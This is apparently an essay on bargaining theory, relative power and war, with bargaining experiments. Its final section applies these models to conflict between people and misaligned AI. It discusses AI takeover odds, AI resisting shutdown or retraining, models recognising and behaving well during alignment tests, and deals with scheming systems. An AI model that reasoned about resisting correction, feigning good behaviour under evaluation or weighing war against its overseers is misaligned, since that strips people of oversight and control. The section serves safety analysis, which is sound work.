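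*The Balance of Power and War* treats the choice of measure as less of a problem, because the alternatives are all strongly correlated. But two measures can agree about most pairs of states, such as the United States and Luxembourg, and still disagree about the close cases needed to test whether parity matters. The new measure also has a selection problem, because it is based on disputes that occurred. If weak states challenge strong ones only when they have some hidden advantage, it will overrate the chances of weak states in general.

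None of this accounts for where the fighting happens. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) criticizes research on relative power for omitting the loss-of-strength gradient, the economist Kenneth Boulding's term for how a state's power declines with distance from home. Suppose A has four times B's capabilities, their capitals are 4,000 kilometers apart, and each side's strength halves with every 2,000 kilometers from its own capital. The two are equally strong at B's capital, but A is four times as strong at the midpoint and sixteen times as strong at its own capital. A dataset that records the ratio as four to one is therefore accurate only if they fight at the midpoint.

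### Power compared with what each side has

Better measurement has changed the result of one test that bears directly on Powell's theory. In *War, Power, and Bargaining* (2008), Reed and three colleagues examined how the risk of conflict depends on the distributions of power and benefits. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis with their own measure, they found instead that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power. Powell's model predicts this result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that either parity or preponderance is dangerous in itself.

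Benefits are still difficult to measure. Powell found that an earlier measure by Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman in effect assumes, for states that do not mind risk, that each side always holds half of what is in dispute. Because that division never varies, the measure cannot be used to test whether a mismatch between power and benefits matters.

Morelli, Ogliari and Hong (2023), in *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, estimated ethnic groups' military power from the groups' characteristics and the outcomes of civil conflicts in Africa and the Middle East. They measured political power partly by the ethnicity of cabinet members. They found that the gap between a group's military and political power was crucial for predicting whether it would fight.

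The causation could run partly the other way, since a government that expects a strong group to rebel may keep that group's members out of the cabinet. Even so, the pattern appears with very different measures of power and benefits. Herrera and colleagues had found it by comparing neighboring countries' troops with their economic output. (Massimo Morelli worked on both of those studies, but not on Carroll and Kenkel's.) No finding about parity alone has held up as well for the outbreak of conflict.

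### Why parity lengthens some wars and shortens others

Researchers agree more about how long wars between states last. D. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam found in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985* (1996) that wars lasted longer when the two sides' forces were more evenly balanced, although strategy and terrain also had large effects. Branislav Slantchev also found in *How Initiators End Their Wars* (2004) that evenly matched opponents fight longer. Slantchev argues that battles between them take longer to show who is likely to win, so each side has reason to keep fighting for better terms.

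A simpler explanation is that neither side can defeat the other quickly. Both explanations predict long wars between equals, so they are hard to tell apart. The finding also covers only wars that started. A weak state that expects a quick defeat will usually concede, so in the lopsided wars in the data, the weak side may have had some reason to think it could hold out. If so, the data understate how much faster an average lopsided war would end than a war between equals.

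Civil wars show the opposite pattern. Butler and Gates (2009), in *Asymmetry, Parity, and (Civil) War*, ask whether theories about the relative power of states apply to a government and a rebel group. One difference is that many rebel groups survive despite being far weaker than the government. In *It Takes Two* (2009), David Cunningham, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Idean Salehyan studied individual pairs of governments and rebel groups and found that wars were shorter when the rebels were strong enough to threaten the government's forces, and longer when weak rebels could avoid defeat.

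The two patterns are compatible if a war's length depends on how quickly either side could win. Suppose that in an open war between equals, each side has a 3 percent chance of a decisive victory in any month. The war will last about 17 months on average. If one side is much stronger, its monthly chance might be 20 percent, and the war will last only about five months. But if the weaker side hides in the mountains, the government might have only a 1 percent chance of destroying it in any month, while the rebels have almost no chance of taking the capital. That war will last about 100 months, much longer than the war between equals.

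On this account, a rebel group that is weak overall may still be a close match for the government in a remote area. The government is dominant around the capital but may not be in the mountains, where it has to supply its army over long distances. Buhaug (2010), in *Dude, Where's My Conflict?*, applies the loss-of-strength gradient to the location of civil wars for this kind of reason. Measured by total troops, such a conflict is a case of extreme preponderance, even if the two sides are close to even wherever they fight.

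Selection may exaggerate the difference. Datasets usually include a rebellion only after it has caused a minimum number of deaths, so a weak group that the police break up in its first week never appears. The weak groups that are included were good at surviving, and an average group of the same size might be defeated very quickly.

Stronger rebels also seem more likely to get a deal. In *Power Parity and Peace?* (2013), Philip Hultquist found that civil wars were more likely to end in a negotiated settlement when the rebels' power was closer to the government's. A government can often tolerate a weak insurgency on its borders without making concessions, but it has more reason to bargain with one that might take the capital. Parity makes settlement easier here in the sense that the two sides are more likely to sign an agreement.

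The damage a war does depends on its intensity as well as its length. If monthly losses are the same, a war that lasts three times as long will kill three times as many people, which would make wars between equally matched states deadlier and civil wars between equally matched sides less deadly. But two armies of equal size can do enormous damage in a few months, while a guerrilla war may continue for decades with relatively few deaths each year. Civilians may also suffer more when rebels are weak. Reed Wood argued in *Rebel Capability and Strategic Violence against Civilians* (2010) that weak groups have little to offer in exchange for support and so rely more on violence to get it.

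### Peace after victory and after stalemate

In civil wars, settlements between equals may be easier to reach but less likely to last. Roy Licklider's *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993* (1995) examined 91 civil wars and found that negotiated settlements broke down more often than military victories, but only in wars over ethnic, religious or other identities. In those wars, genocide was also more common after a military victory. Peace may last after a victory partly because the winner has killed or driven out the people who could have resisted, and that would be a poor reason to prefer victory to compromise.

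Which side wins also matters. Monica Duffy Toft found in *Ending Civil Wars* (2010) that peace was more durable after rebel victories than after government victories or negotiated settlements. This suggests that the winner's dominance is not the only thing that keeps the peace. A government that wins may leave the original grievances in place, while rebels have to build support to win and may govern differently afterward.

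Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) studied ceasefires in wars between states after the Second World War. Peace lasted longer after a decisive victory than after a stalemate, but it also helped if the agreement included demilitarized zones, peacekeepers or joint commissions to settle disputes. Two equals that fight to a draw can therefore improve their chances of staying at peace, without either becoming dominant, by separating their armies and giving each side a way to check what the other is doing.

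The peace that Blainey observed after crushing victories may owe more to the losers' inability to fight than to agreement about who was stronger. *Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026) argues that this inability is probably temporary, even when the victor has replaced the defeated state's government or abolished the state. On this account, the peace lasts only while the loser is weak, even if both sides still agree about who won the last war.

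In *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999), Suzanne Werner found that wars between states were more likely to resume when the former enemies' relative power changed, because one of them then had a reason to demand new terms. A decisive victory does little to prevent such a change if the loser has more room to recover than the winner has to grow. A stalemate may last for decades if neither side gains on the other, as it has in Korea since 1953.

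## Evidence from bargaining experiments with people

Pairs of states with equal power also differ from unequal pairs in age, location and history, which makes the effect of power hard to isolate. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning strength at random, and they can tell both players exactly how strong each one is. In the experiment that tests parity most directly, players of nearly equal strength fought less than unequal players when they had to work out a division themselves. When players could only accept or refuse a fixed division, the balance of power made no clear difference to how much they fought.

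### Fixed offers and free demands

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, paid 288 students in Munich to bargain in pairs over 549 points, worth about 11 euros. If a pair failed to agree, the two players fought for the whole prize in a Tullock contest, buying tokens to improve their chances. In near-equal pairs, one player paid 4 points per token and the other 5. In unequal pairs, the prices were 2 and 7. Both players knew both prices. Everyone played 30 rounds against randomly drawn opponents, with the cheaper tokens assigned at random each round.

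Half of the students could only accept or refuse a fixed division. The division gave both players equal gains over fighting, so near-equals were offered 305 and 244 points, and unequal pairs 427 and 122. The other students named their demands at the same time and fought if the two demands added up to more than the prize.

| | Near-equal, fixed division | Unequal, fixed division | Near-equal, own demands | Unequal, own demands |
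|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that fought | 33.6% | 35.9% | 26.9% | 53.2% |
| Spending per fight, as a share of the prize | 58% | 51% | 56% | 41% |
| Average loss over all pairs | 19% | 18% | 17% | 27% |

When the division was fixed, the small difference between near-equal and unequal pairs could easily be due to chance. This fits the baseline model's prediction that power affects who gets what but not whether the sides agree, although the model also predicts that nobody will fight. When players named their own demands, unequal pairs fought about twice as often as near-equal pairs.

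Fights between near-equals used up more points, as contest theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant when the division was fixed. The last row of the table includes the points players spent on tokens and any part of the prize they left unclaimed. Unequal pairs who named their own demands used up the fewest points per fight, but they fought so often that they still lost the most overall.

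The weaker player was usually the one who refused a fixed division. Among near-equals, weaker players refused 30 percent of the time and stronger players 9 percent. In unequal pairs, the figures were 33 and 9 percent. These refusals are puzzling because a weaker player in an unequal pair gave up a sure 122 points for a fight worth about 27. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some players wanted to finish ahead of their opponent, which the weaker player could do only by winning a fight. Biologists have described a similar "desperado effect" in animals. An animal that always gives way will always lose, so it may do better to risk a fight.

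Some weaker players may also have misjudged the odds. The students could try out moves on an on-screen calculator. Judging by the numbers they entered, weaker players in unequal pairs expected to win 42 percent of the time, when in theory they should have won 22 percent. Their refusal rate fell to about 20 percent in later rounds, so some of the refusals were probably due to inexperience.

### Why a fixed division helps unequal pairs

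The fixed division reduced fighting in unequal pairs from 53 to 36 percent. It seems to have increased fighting in nearly equal pairs from 27 to 34 percent, though the evidence for this increase is weaker.

Near-equals needed little help because an even split was an obvious division to aim for. Two thirds of their demands were for half the prize, and 46 percent of pairs split it evenly. In unequal pairs, only 13 percent of demands were for half, fewer than 1 percent of pairs split the prize evenly, and demands varied much more.

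People also accept less than they would ask for. In unequal pairs, 89 percent of weaker players' demands were for more than 122 points, but only a third of weaker players refused 122 when the alternative was a fight. Similarly, 26 percent of stronger players' demands were for more than 427 points, but stronger players refused 427 only 9 percent of the time.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether unequal pairs fought because they lacked an obvious division to agree on. They showed another group the same division as a suggestion and let the players name their own demands. Unequal pairs still fought 51 percent of the time, and near-equal pairs fought 32 percent. The suggestion had no clear effect on either. A fixed division seems to help unequal pairs mainly because it stops both players from asking for more.

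Among near-equals, a fixed division can backfire because people disagree about whether a slight advantage deserves a reward. When Herbst and colleagues offered near-equals an even split, 37 percent of pairs fought, and this time the stronger players made most of the refusals. Suppose 35 percent of stronger players insist on a reward for their advantage, and 30 percent of weaker players insist on half. A fixed division that rewards strength will then fail 30 percent of the time, and an even one will fail 35 percent of the time. If both players name their own demands, they clash only when both insist, which happens about 10 percent of the time. In the experiment, 27 percent of near-equal pairs who named their own demands clashed, so they must have had other reasons too.

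Two more groups received divisions that did not match their strength. When near-equals had to choose between fighting and a division of 427 and 122 points, weaker players refused the division 62 percent of the time. They could expect 108 points from a fight, so they had little to lose. When unequal pairs were restricted to a division of 305 and 244, stronger players, who could expect more from fighting, refused 45 percent of the time. Fighting increased in both groups, although among unequal pairs the increase was statistically clear only in later rounds. These results support Powell's view that fighting depends on the gap between power and shares.

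Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, found that a mismatch between power and the proposed division also makes fighting more likely between exact equals. Their players had to share a prize after defeating a common enemy. According to Herbst and colleagues, the share of pairs that fought rose from 24 to 55 percent when the proposed division changed from an even split to 70–30. Former allies may feel more entitled to equal treatment than strangers do, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere.

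In *When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014), players could either fight over a prize or let a coin toss decide who got it. The coin gave each player an even chance regardless of strength, which suits equals but gives a stronger player a reason to fight. This mismatch between terms and strength also limits what we can learn from the experiment, because parity could promote peace there but not where the terms can reflect the players' strength.

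### The pull of the even split

People who bargain with unequal power tend to settle closer to an even split than theory predicts. Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich measured this in a 2013 experiment where both players knew what each would get if they failed to agree. The researchers varied these fallback payoffs from round to round, and players adjusted only about half as much as theory predicted.

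Suppose A and B are dividing a prize of 100, and A would get 60 and B 10 if they failed to agree. Splitting the remaining 30 equally would give A 75. If A's share moves only half that far from an even split, A gets 62.5, barely more than its fallback payoff. With fallback payoffs of 70 and 0, the same half adjustment would give A 67.5, so A would do better to refuse. A tendency toward even splits is therefore harmless between equals, but it can prevent a deal when one side is much stronger.

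The unequal pairs in Munich fit this pattern closely. When they settled, the stronger player got 64 percent of the points they divided, about halfway between an even split and the 78 percent that the fixed division would have given. That averaged 312 points, slightly less than the 318 that stronger players got when they fought. The weaker players got all the benefit of settling, so the stronger players had little reason to demand less.

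Unequal power does not always lead to more conflict, even when people make their own offers. Katri Sieberg and four colleagues (2013) asked 144 students at the University of Virginia to divide 10 dollars. One player made a demand, and the other could accept it or make a counteroffer. If they disagreed after that, each paid 2 dollars and a die roll decided who won. The first player's chance of winning was set at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. About a quarter of the encounters ended in conflict, and the researchers found no clear link between unequal power and early agreement.

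The order of moves may explain why this result differs from the one in Munich. The Virginia players could respond to their opponent's demands, while the Munich players had to guess them, which is harder when there is no obvious division. If this is right, parity helps most when the sides must commit to demands without first hearing each other's.

The Virginia results also offer slight support for Powell. In later rounds, conflict was most common when the first player had a 0.8 chance of winning. Because that player began with only 3 of the 10 dollars, this was also the case in which power and the initial division were furthest apart. A 0.2 chance is equally lopsided but closer to the initial division, and it produced no similar spike in conflict.

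### When both sides can make threats

In the experiments described so far, players could harm each other only after bargaining had failed. Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss studied what happens when people can use threats while they bargain. In *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960), two players each ran an imaginary trucking company and lost money for every second a delivery took. Their shortest routes shared a one-lane road, which they entered from opposite ends, so one had to let the other through. In some pairs, one player had a gate that could block the other's truck. In other pairs, both players had gates, or neither did.

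Over twenty deliveries, pairs without gates made a joint profit of about 2 dollars in imaginary money. Pairs with one gate lost about 4 dollars, and pairs with two gates lost almost 9. Even the players without a gate in one-gate pairs did better than players in pairs with two gates.

Adding a second gate makes the players more equal, but it also increases the total harm they can do, so the experiment cannot show whether parity itself makes conflicts worse. The players without gates were also equals, and they did best of all.

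In *Coercive Capability in Conflict* (1988), Edward Lawler, Rebecca Ford and Mary Blegen found that equals attacked each other less often when both could do more damage, and that unequal pairs attacked more often than equal ones. This suggests that mutual deterrence can work between equals, at least when an attack does serious damage. Other experiments on retaliation have given mixed results. Unequal power led to escalation in some games where players contribute to a common fund, but Friedel Bolle and colleagues (2010) found no such effect in their "Vendetta Game."

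### Fighting a rising rival

Experiments also support the theory of preventive war, though people's behavior matches it only loosely. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011), 72 students played a repeated bargaining game based on Fearon's model. In each period, the rising player proposed a division, and the declining player could accept it or fight. The declining player's chance of winning a fight fell from 0.7 in the first period to 0.3 in every later one. After each period, the game continued with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the group.

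A longer future often helps people cooperate, because they can punish each other for cheating. In this game it should make cooperation harder, because one generous offer cannot make up for many periods in a weak position. The theory predicts that war is unavoidable when the game is likely to continue, and that an offer of 73 percent of the prize should keep the peace when it is not. Once the students had some experience, declining players rejected 63 percent of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 percent when it was not. For offers of at least 70 percent of the prize, the rates were 61 and 35 percent. Many players fought even when the game was unlikely to continue, partly because the average offer was only 63 percent.

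In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested students in Nanjing with a simpler game. In each of two stages, a rising player offers a declining player part of 10 tokens. The declining player can accept, or fight for all 20 tokens at a cost of 5 to each player. The declining player's chance of winning is 0.8 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second. Fighting in the first stage is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so the theory predicts war every time. If the declining player starts with a 0.7 chance, fighting is worth 9 tokens, and the theory predicts peace.

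Among declining players, 57 percent fought in the first stage when they started with a 0.8 chance of winning, compared with 41 percent when they started with a 0.7 chance. With an even chance, fighting would be worth only 5 tokens, so a declining player would be easy to satisfy. Abbink and colleagues did not test that case, but their results fit the earlier finding that a declining side is harder to keep at peace if it starts out dominant than if it starts out equal.

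They also changed the game in other ways, keeping the initial chance at 0.8:

| Version of the game | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
|---|---|
| Original game | 57% |
| Rising player's promise is binding | 44% |
| Same opponent in every round | 37% |
| Two minutes of free conversation before each round | 29% |
| Fighting costs each player 9 tokens | 27% |
| Fighting costs each player 1 token | 72% |

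Binding promises should have eliminated war, but 42 percent of the time the rising player promised less than the 11 tokens that fighting was worth to the declining player. Even when the promise was large enough, 32 percent of declining players fought. On average, rising players gained nothing from being able to make binding promises, because some promised more than they needed to.

Talking helped players agree, even though nothing they said was binding. In the original game, rising players also announced what they planned to offer in the second stage, but declining players ignored these announcements. Players who could talk often agreed to split the total evenly, by giving the declining player either all 10 tokens in the first stage or 5 in each stage. Declining players refused a first offer of 5 tokens 31 percent of the time when they could talk, compared with 66 percent when they could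 not.

Other promises that players could break have had mixed effects. According to Abbink and colleagues, Erik Kimbrough and Roman Sheremeta found in 2013 that side payments reduced conflict only if they were binding. In 2015, Kimbrough and others found that a coin toss could reduce conflict even when the loser was free to fight. This supports the earlier suggestion that two sides might use a lottery to settle a dispute over something they can't divide, although a loss is much easier to accept in a laboratory than in a dispute over a throne.

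### Small stakes, known strengths and students

The small stakes mainly affect how often people fight. In Nanjing, wars became rare in the later rounds when each player had to pay 9 tokens to fight. A real war costs far more than any laboratory fight, so we can infer little about how often governments would fight from the third or half of pairs that did. Comparisons between groups that play for the same stakes are more informative. Anbarci and Feltovich found that players were still drawn to the even split when the stakes changed moderately.

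A more serious limitation is that the players in most of these experiments knew each other's strength, which left less room for the disagreements about relative strength that Blainey blamed for wars. The Munich finding that near-equals fight less therefore does not refute Blainey, and it applies best when both sides can see that they are nearly equal.

*Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* reports an experiment in which bargaining failed more than three times as often after an easy task as after a hard one. People often overrate themselves relative to others after an easy task, so the result suggests that overconfidence makes agreement harder to reach. The failures after the easy task occurred when the players had little to gain by agreeing. When they had a lot to gain, every pair reached a deal. This fits the rule that overconfidence prevents a settlement only if it outweighs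 what the two sides would save by settling.

It matters less that the players were students. Military officers may look for different information before deciding, but Tingley sees no clear reason they would respond to a longer future in the opposite way. Students in that experiment also moved closer to the theory's predictions as they gained experience, and experienced negotiators might start out closer to those predictions.

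The random assignment of roles may matter more. A student who was weak in one round could be strong in the next, so an unequal division was fair over the whole session. But a weak state or ethnic minority may expect to stay weak for decades. If people refuse unequal deals partly because they resent getting less, the Munich experiment may understate how often the weaker side would refuse when it expects every future deal to be unequal too.

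## People and AI systems of comparable power

If people build AI systems whose goals differ from theirs, the two could come into conflict over who controls computers, energy and money. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies the bargaining model to such conflicts and argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely. The model requires only that AI systems pursue goals consistently and take account of what people are likely to do, so they don't need to have feelings. It would not apply to a system that did harm without responding to threats or offers.

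### The middle range of power

Goldstein considers systems with roughly human abilities, which could carry out cyberattacks or drone attacks but could also lose a war. Much weaker systems pose little risk even if their goals conflict with ours. Much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with us than a person who steps on an anthill has to bargain with the ants. Strategic conflict therefore arises in the wide range between these extremes.

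Comparable power covers a much wider range than parity. AI systems with human-level skills might have a 5 percent chance of winning a war or a 70 percent chance, depending on how many computers they control and whether they can act together. Goldstein thinks they could fight without a government of their own, for example as guerrillas in a civil war. But Goldstein also cites Thomas Schelling's observation that a mob of twenty may fail to overpower one man with six bullets if its members can't coordinate.

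In the baseline model, an AI that was certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting would take everything without a war. This would still be a catastrophe for people.

Goldstein's version of the bargaining range needs a correction. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of the resources in dispute, and A would win with probability p. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Goldstein gives these two numbers as the limits of A's share, but the second is the least that B will accept for itself. A's share can therefore lie anywhere between

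p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

This range always has width d. If the odds are even and a fifth of the resources are at risk, it runs from 0.4 to 0.6, whereas Goldstein's limits would both be 0.4. The slip does not affect the rest of the argument, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe the same case correctly in *AI Rights for Human Safety*.

### Three causes of war

Goldstein's first cause is poor information about strength. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to its odds in a war. Such a war would have no precedent, much of it might take place on computer networks, and biological weapons would not harm software. Developers also understand little about how their systems reach decisions, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may not do so elsewhere.

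Uncertainty alone does not rule out a deal, so Goldstein also gives reasons the two sides might disagree about the odds. People and AI systems may analyze the same evidence differently, and either may bluff. People may be overconfident because they can only imagine an AI as a docile servant.

Suppose people are certain that they would win a war against an AI, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. They will insist on at least 0.8 of the resources. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 20 percent, it will settle for 0.16, so a deal is possible. If it puts its chance at 30 percent, it needs 0.24, and no deal can satisfy both. Human overconfidence is therefore fairly harmless while AI systems are weak, but it can cause a war well before they reach parity with people.

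The second cause is power shifts. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, though some abilities appear suddenly, and they may increasingly help to build their successors. People would then be losing relative power, which would give them a reason to act while they could still win. Some compromises would also shift power, weakening an AI that accepted an off-switch or strengthening one that won the right to improve itself.

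The comparison with a rising state is imperfect, however. People build AI systems, so they could slow the shift without a war if companies and governments did not fear falling behind each other. Although AI systems as a group are growing stronger, an individual system may expect its developer to replace it soon with one that has different goals. Such a system would also be in decline, so it may have more reason to act early than to wait.

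Goldstein's third cause is a lack of focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect. Coastlines, the taboo on nuclear weapons and the distinction between soldiers and civilians have all helped to limit wars. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return for similar restraint, and their data centers may stand inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So holding back makes sense only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

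This could explain why a war would escalate, but not why it would start. It might even make war less likely, because a war that neither side can limit destroys more, which widens the bargaining range.

Very little of this difficulty depends on parity. People and AI systems lack focal points and have trouble judging each other's strength mostly because they are so unlike each other, and the balance of power shifts because AI is improving quickly. All these problems could arise with an AI that had a one-in-ten chance of winning, and might not arise between two equal sides that were similar and changed slowly. Parity matters mainly because a given error about strength changes the estimated odds of winning more when the sides are closely matched.

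Goldstein's remedies address the same conditions. Better tests, war games and research into how AI systems work internally would improve information. Limits on the growth of AI capabilities would slow the power shift. People could create focal points by publishing a list that matches each city to a computing cluster, or by giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. Goldstein also suggests democratic institutions for AI systems, since democracies rarely fight each other.

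Some of these remedies conflict. Goldstein recommends building AI systems with varied designs to make it harder for them to act together, but a state of their own would help them organize. Limits on growth seem the most useful, because they also keep measurements of AI strength accurate for longer.

### The risk when AI systems own nothing

Current law treats AI systems as their developers' property, so the systems have no recognized share of anything. In Powell's model, the gap between an AI's power and its share is therefore its chance of winning, p. So the risk of war is p − p² when p is at most 1/2, and it stays at 1/4 when p is higher.

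| AI's chance of winning | 5% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of war if the AI holds nothing | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of war if the AI holds a tenth | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The risk of war between people and AI systems rises as human dominance fades, then stays level once the two are equally powerful. As AI grows stronger beyond that point, people become more likely to lose a war if one occurs.

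The figures assume that each side thinks the damage the other would suffer by fighting could equally well be worth anything from zero to the full value of the prize. They also assume that both sides agree on the AI's chance of winning, that this chance stays fixed, and that the AI could keep any share people gave it. If both knew war would do each of them damage worth at least a tenth of the prize, an AI with a 5 percent chance would not fight at all. But an AI that expects its developer to delete it may think it has nothing to lose. If people knew this, they could still satisfy it with 5 percent of the prize.

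The AI's goals may also overlap with people's. Suppose an AI gets 40 percent of what it wants under human control, even after a failed rebellion. Winning would add only the other 60 percent, so a 30 percent chance of winning gives it an expected gain of 18 percent, before subtracting what it would lose by fighting. If its goals didn't overlap with people's at all, the expected gain would be 30 percent. Partly aligning an AI's goals therefore makes it less willing to fight, even if it owns nothing.

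### Peace through human dominance

The table suggests that people are safest while AI systems have little chance of winning. Michael Cohen and colleagues propose keeping it that way through legal limits on the development of dangerously capable systems. Salib and Goldstein, who cite this proposal, think a ban on such systems until developers can make them safe might be wise, but that it faces political and international obstacles.

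Human dominance seems to account for much of our present safety. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with goals their developers did not intend. It rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

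The evaluation group METR reviewed this claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report and took no new measurements.

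If AI systems are safe because they are weak, people need to know when they stop being weak. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

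Models that suspect they are being tested are even harder to assess. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic says one limitation of its own assessment is that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

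Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, passing one lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 9.6 percent. A hundred independent tests would be much more informative, since a dangerous model would pass all of them less than 2 percent of the time. But tests often resemble each other, so a model that recognizes one may recognize the rest. A model that suspects a test may also behave the same way when it doesn't.

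An AI that would lose a conflict with people also has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, so years of good behavior while people are dominant may not show what it wants or how it would behave if it were as powerful as they are.

### Deals with weak AI systems

Developers could instead give AI systems a reason to cooperate while the systems are still weak. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the likelihood of AI aggression depends on how much an AI expects to gain from cooperating compared with aggression, which might fail. If developers can't make AI systems reliably safe, Shulman suggests that they build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy and make credible commitments that reduce how much more an AI would gain from successful aggression than from cooperation.

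Suppose an AI gets 90 percent of what it wants from 1 percent of the world's resources. It will prefer that 1 percent to a war for everything unless its chance of winning is above 90 percent. This deal leaves people with 99 percent of the resources, and it works as well when the two sides are equally powerful as when people are much stronger. By contrast, an AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity, and loses nothing by fighting, will accept 5 percent when its chance of winning is 5 percent but will want half when the sides are equally powerful.

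Deals with this second kind of AI therefore require people to give up the least early on. *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, proposes that a misaligned system unlikely to succeed in a takeover could reveal its goals or do useful safety work in exchange for later payment. Such a deal would give people information as well as peace, but the AI would have to trust them to pay once they had what they wanted.

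### Rights and trade

Salib and Goldstein doubt that weak systems are the main problem. They focus on moderately powerful systems, as Goldstein does in separate work, and propose making peace more valuable by letting these systems trade. They start from a game in which people and AI systems can each attack or leave the other alone. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack by people, since either would stop it from pursuing its goals.

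| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would have had if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law creates this situation. A company gains by replacing a misaligned AI with a better one, the AI has reason to resist, and the government will side with the company. Threats of punishment won't deter an AI that already expects to lose everything.

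A law against deleting AI systems might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose that when people attack an AI that does not fight back, the law moves 1,500 of their 5,000 payoff to the AI. The AI then prefers obeying to rebelling, which would give it 1,000, and people prefer the remaining 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if the attack were worth only 3,999 to people, no transfer would work, because the AI would need at least 1,000, which would leave people with less than 3,000.

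Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a surprise attack.

This calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein think impatience would only increase the number of trades required, but enough of it would make any number insufficient. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Each side would then have to value gains a year away at more than about 80 percent of gains today if they trade daily, or about 97 percent if they trade weekly.

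A bigger problem is that the winner of a war could use what it captured to produce more. If an AI could produce 4 alone in the time it takes to make a trade worth 3, the gains from trade would never catch up with the gains from war. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI that is better than people at everything may gain by leaving them less valuable work, such as maintaining data centers. They accept that this fails if people use up energy or other scarce resources that are worth more to the AI than their work. Whether trade can keep the peace therefore depends on what people can still offer as well as on the balance of power.

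Even if trade is worth more than an attack, each side may attack because it expects the other to. If lasting trade is worth V, a side prefers peace only if it thinks the chance that the other side will be peaceful is greater than

1,000/(V − 4,000).

Just after the 1,667th trade, this is 99.9 percent. It falls to 50 percent if V rises to 6,000, and to 10 percent if V rises to 14,000. The main benefit of a lot of trade may be that the sides need to trust each other much less.

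Property rights also give AI systems a recognized share of resources, which reduces the mismatch between power and share in Powell's model, but AI systems can use wealth to gain power. Suppose an AI with no recognized share and a 30 percent chance of winning a war uses its rights to acquire a fifth of all resources, raising its chance to 60 percent. The gap between its power and its share grows from 0.3 to 0.4, and the risk of war rises from 0.21 to 0.24.

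Salib and Goldstein would limit this danger by denying AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities secret. They also suggest that people prepare to cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems more than it would hurt people. They argue that rights would not make war more likely, because war is practically certain without them. This is true given the payoffs in their model, but in Powell's model an AI with no rights and a 30 percent chance of winning would probably remain at peace.

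### Whether AI systems would believe human promises

These deals all depend on people keeping their word when they could get away with breaking it. Suppose an AI would win a war with probability p, would lose nothing by trying, and believes with probability t that people will keep a promise to give it a share s of the resources. It accepts only if t × s is at least p. An AI with a 5 percent chance of winning and 50 percent trust will accept a promise of 10 percent of the resources. With the same trust and a 30 percent chance of winning, it will want 60 percent. If its trust is lower than its chance of winning, it will reject even a promise of all the resources.

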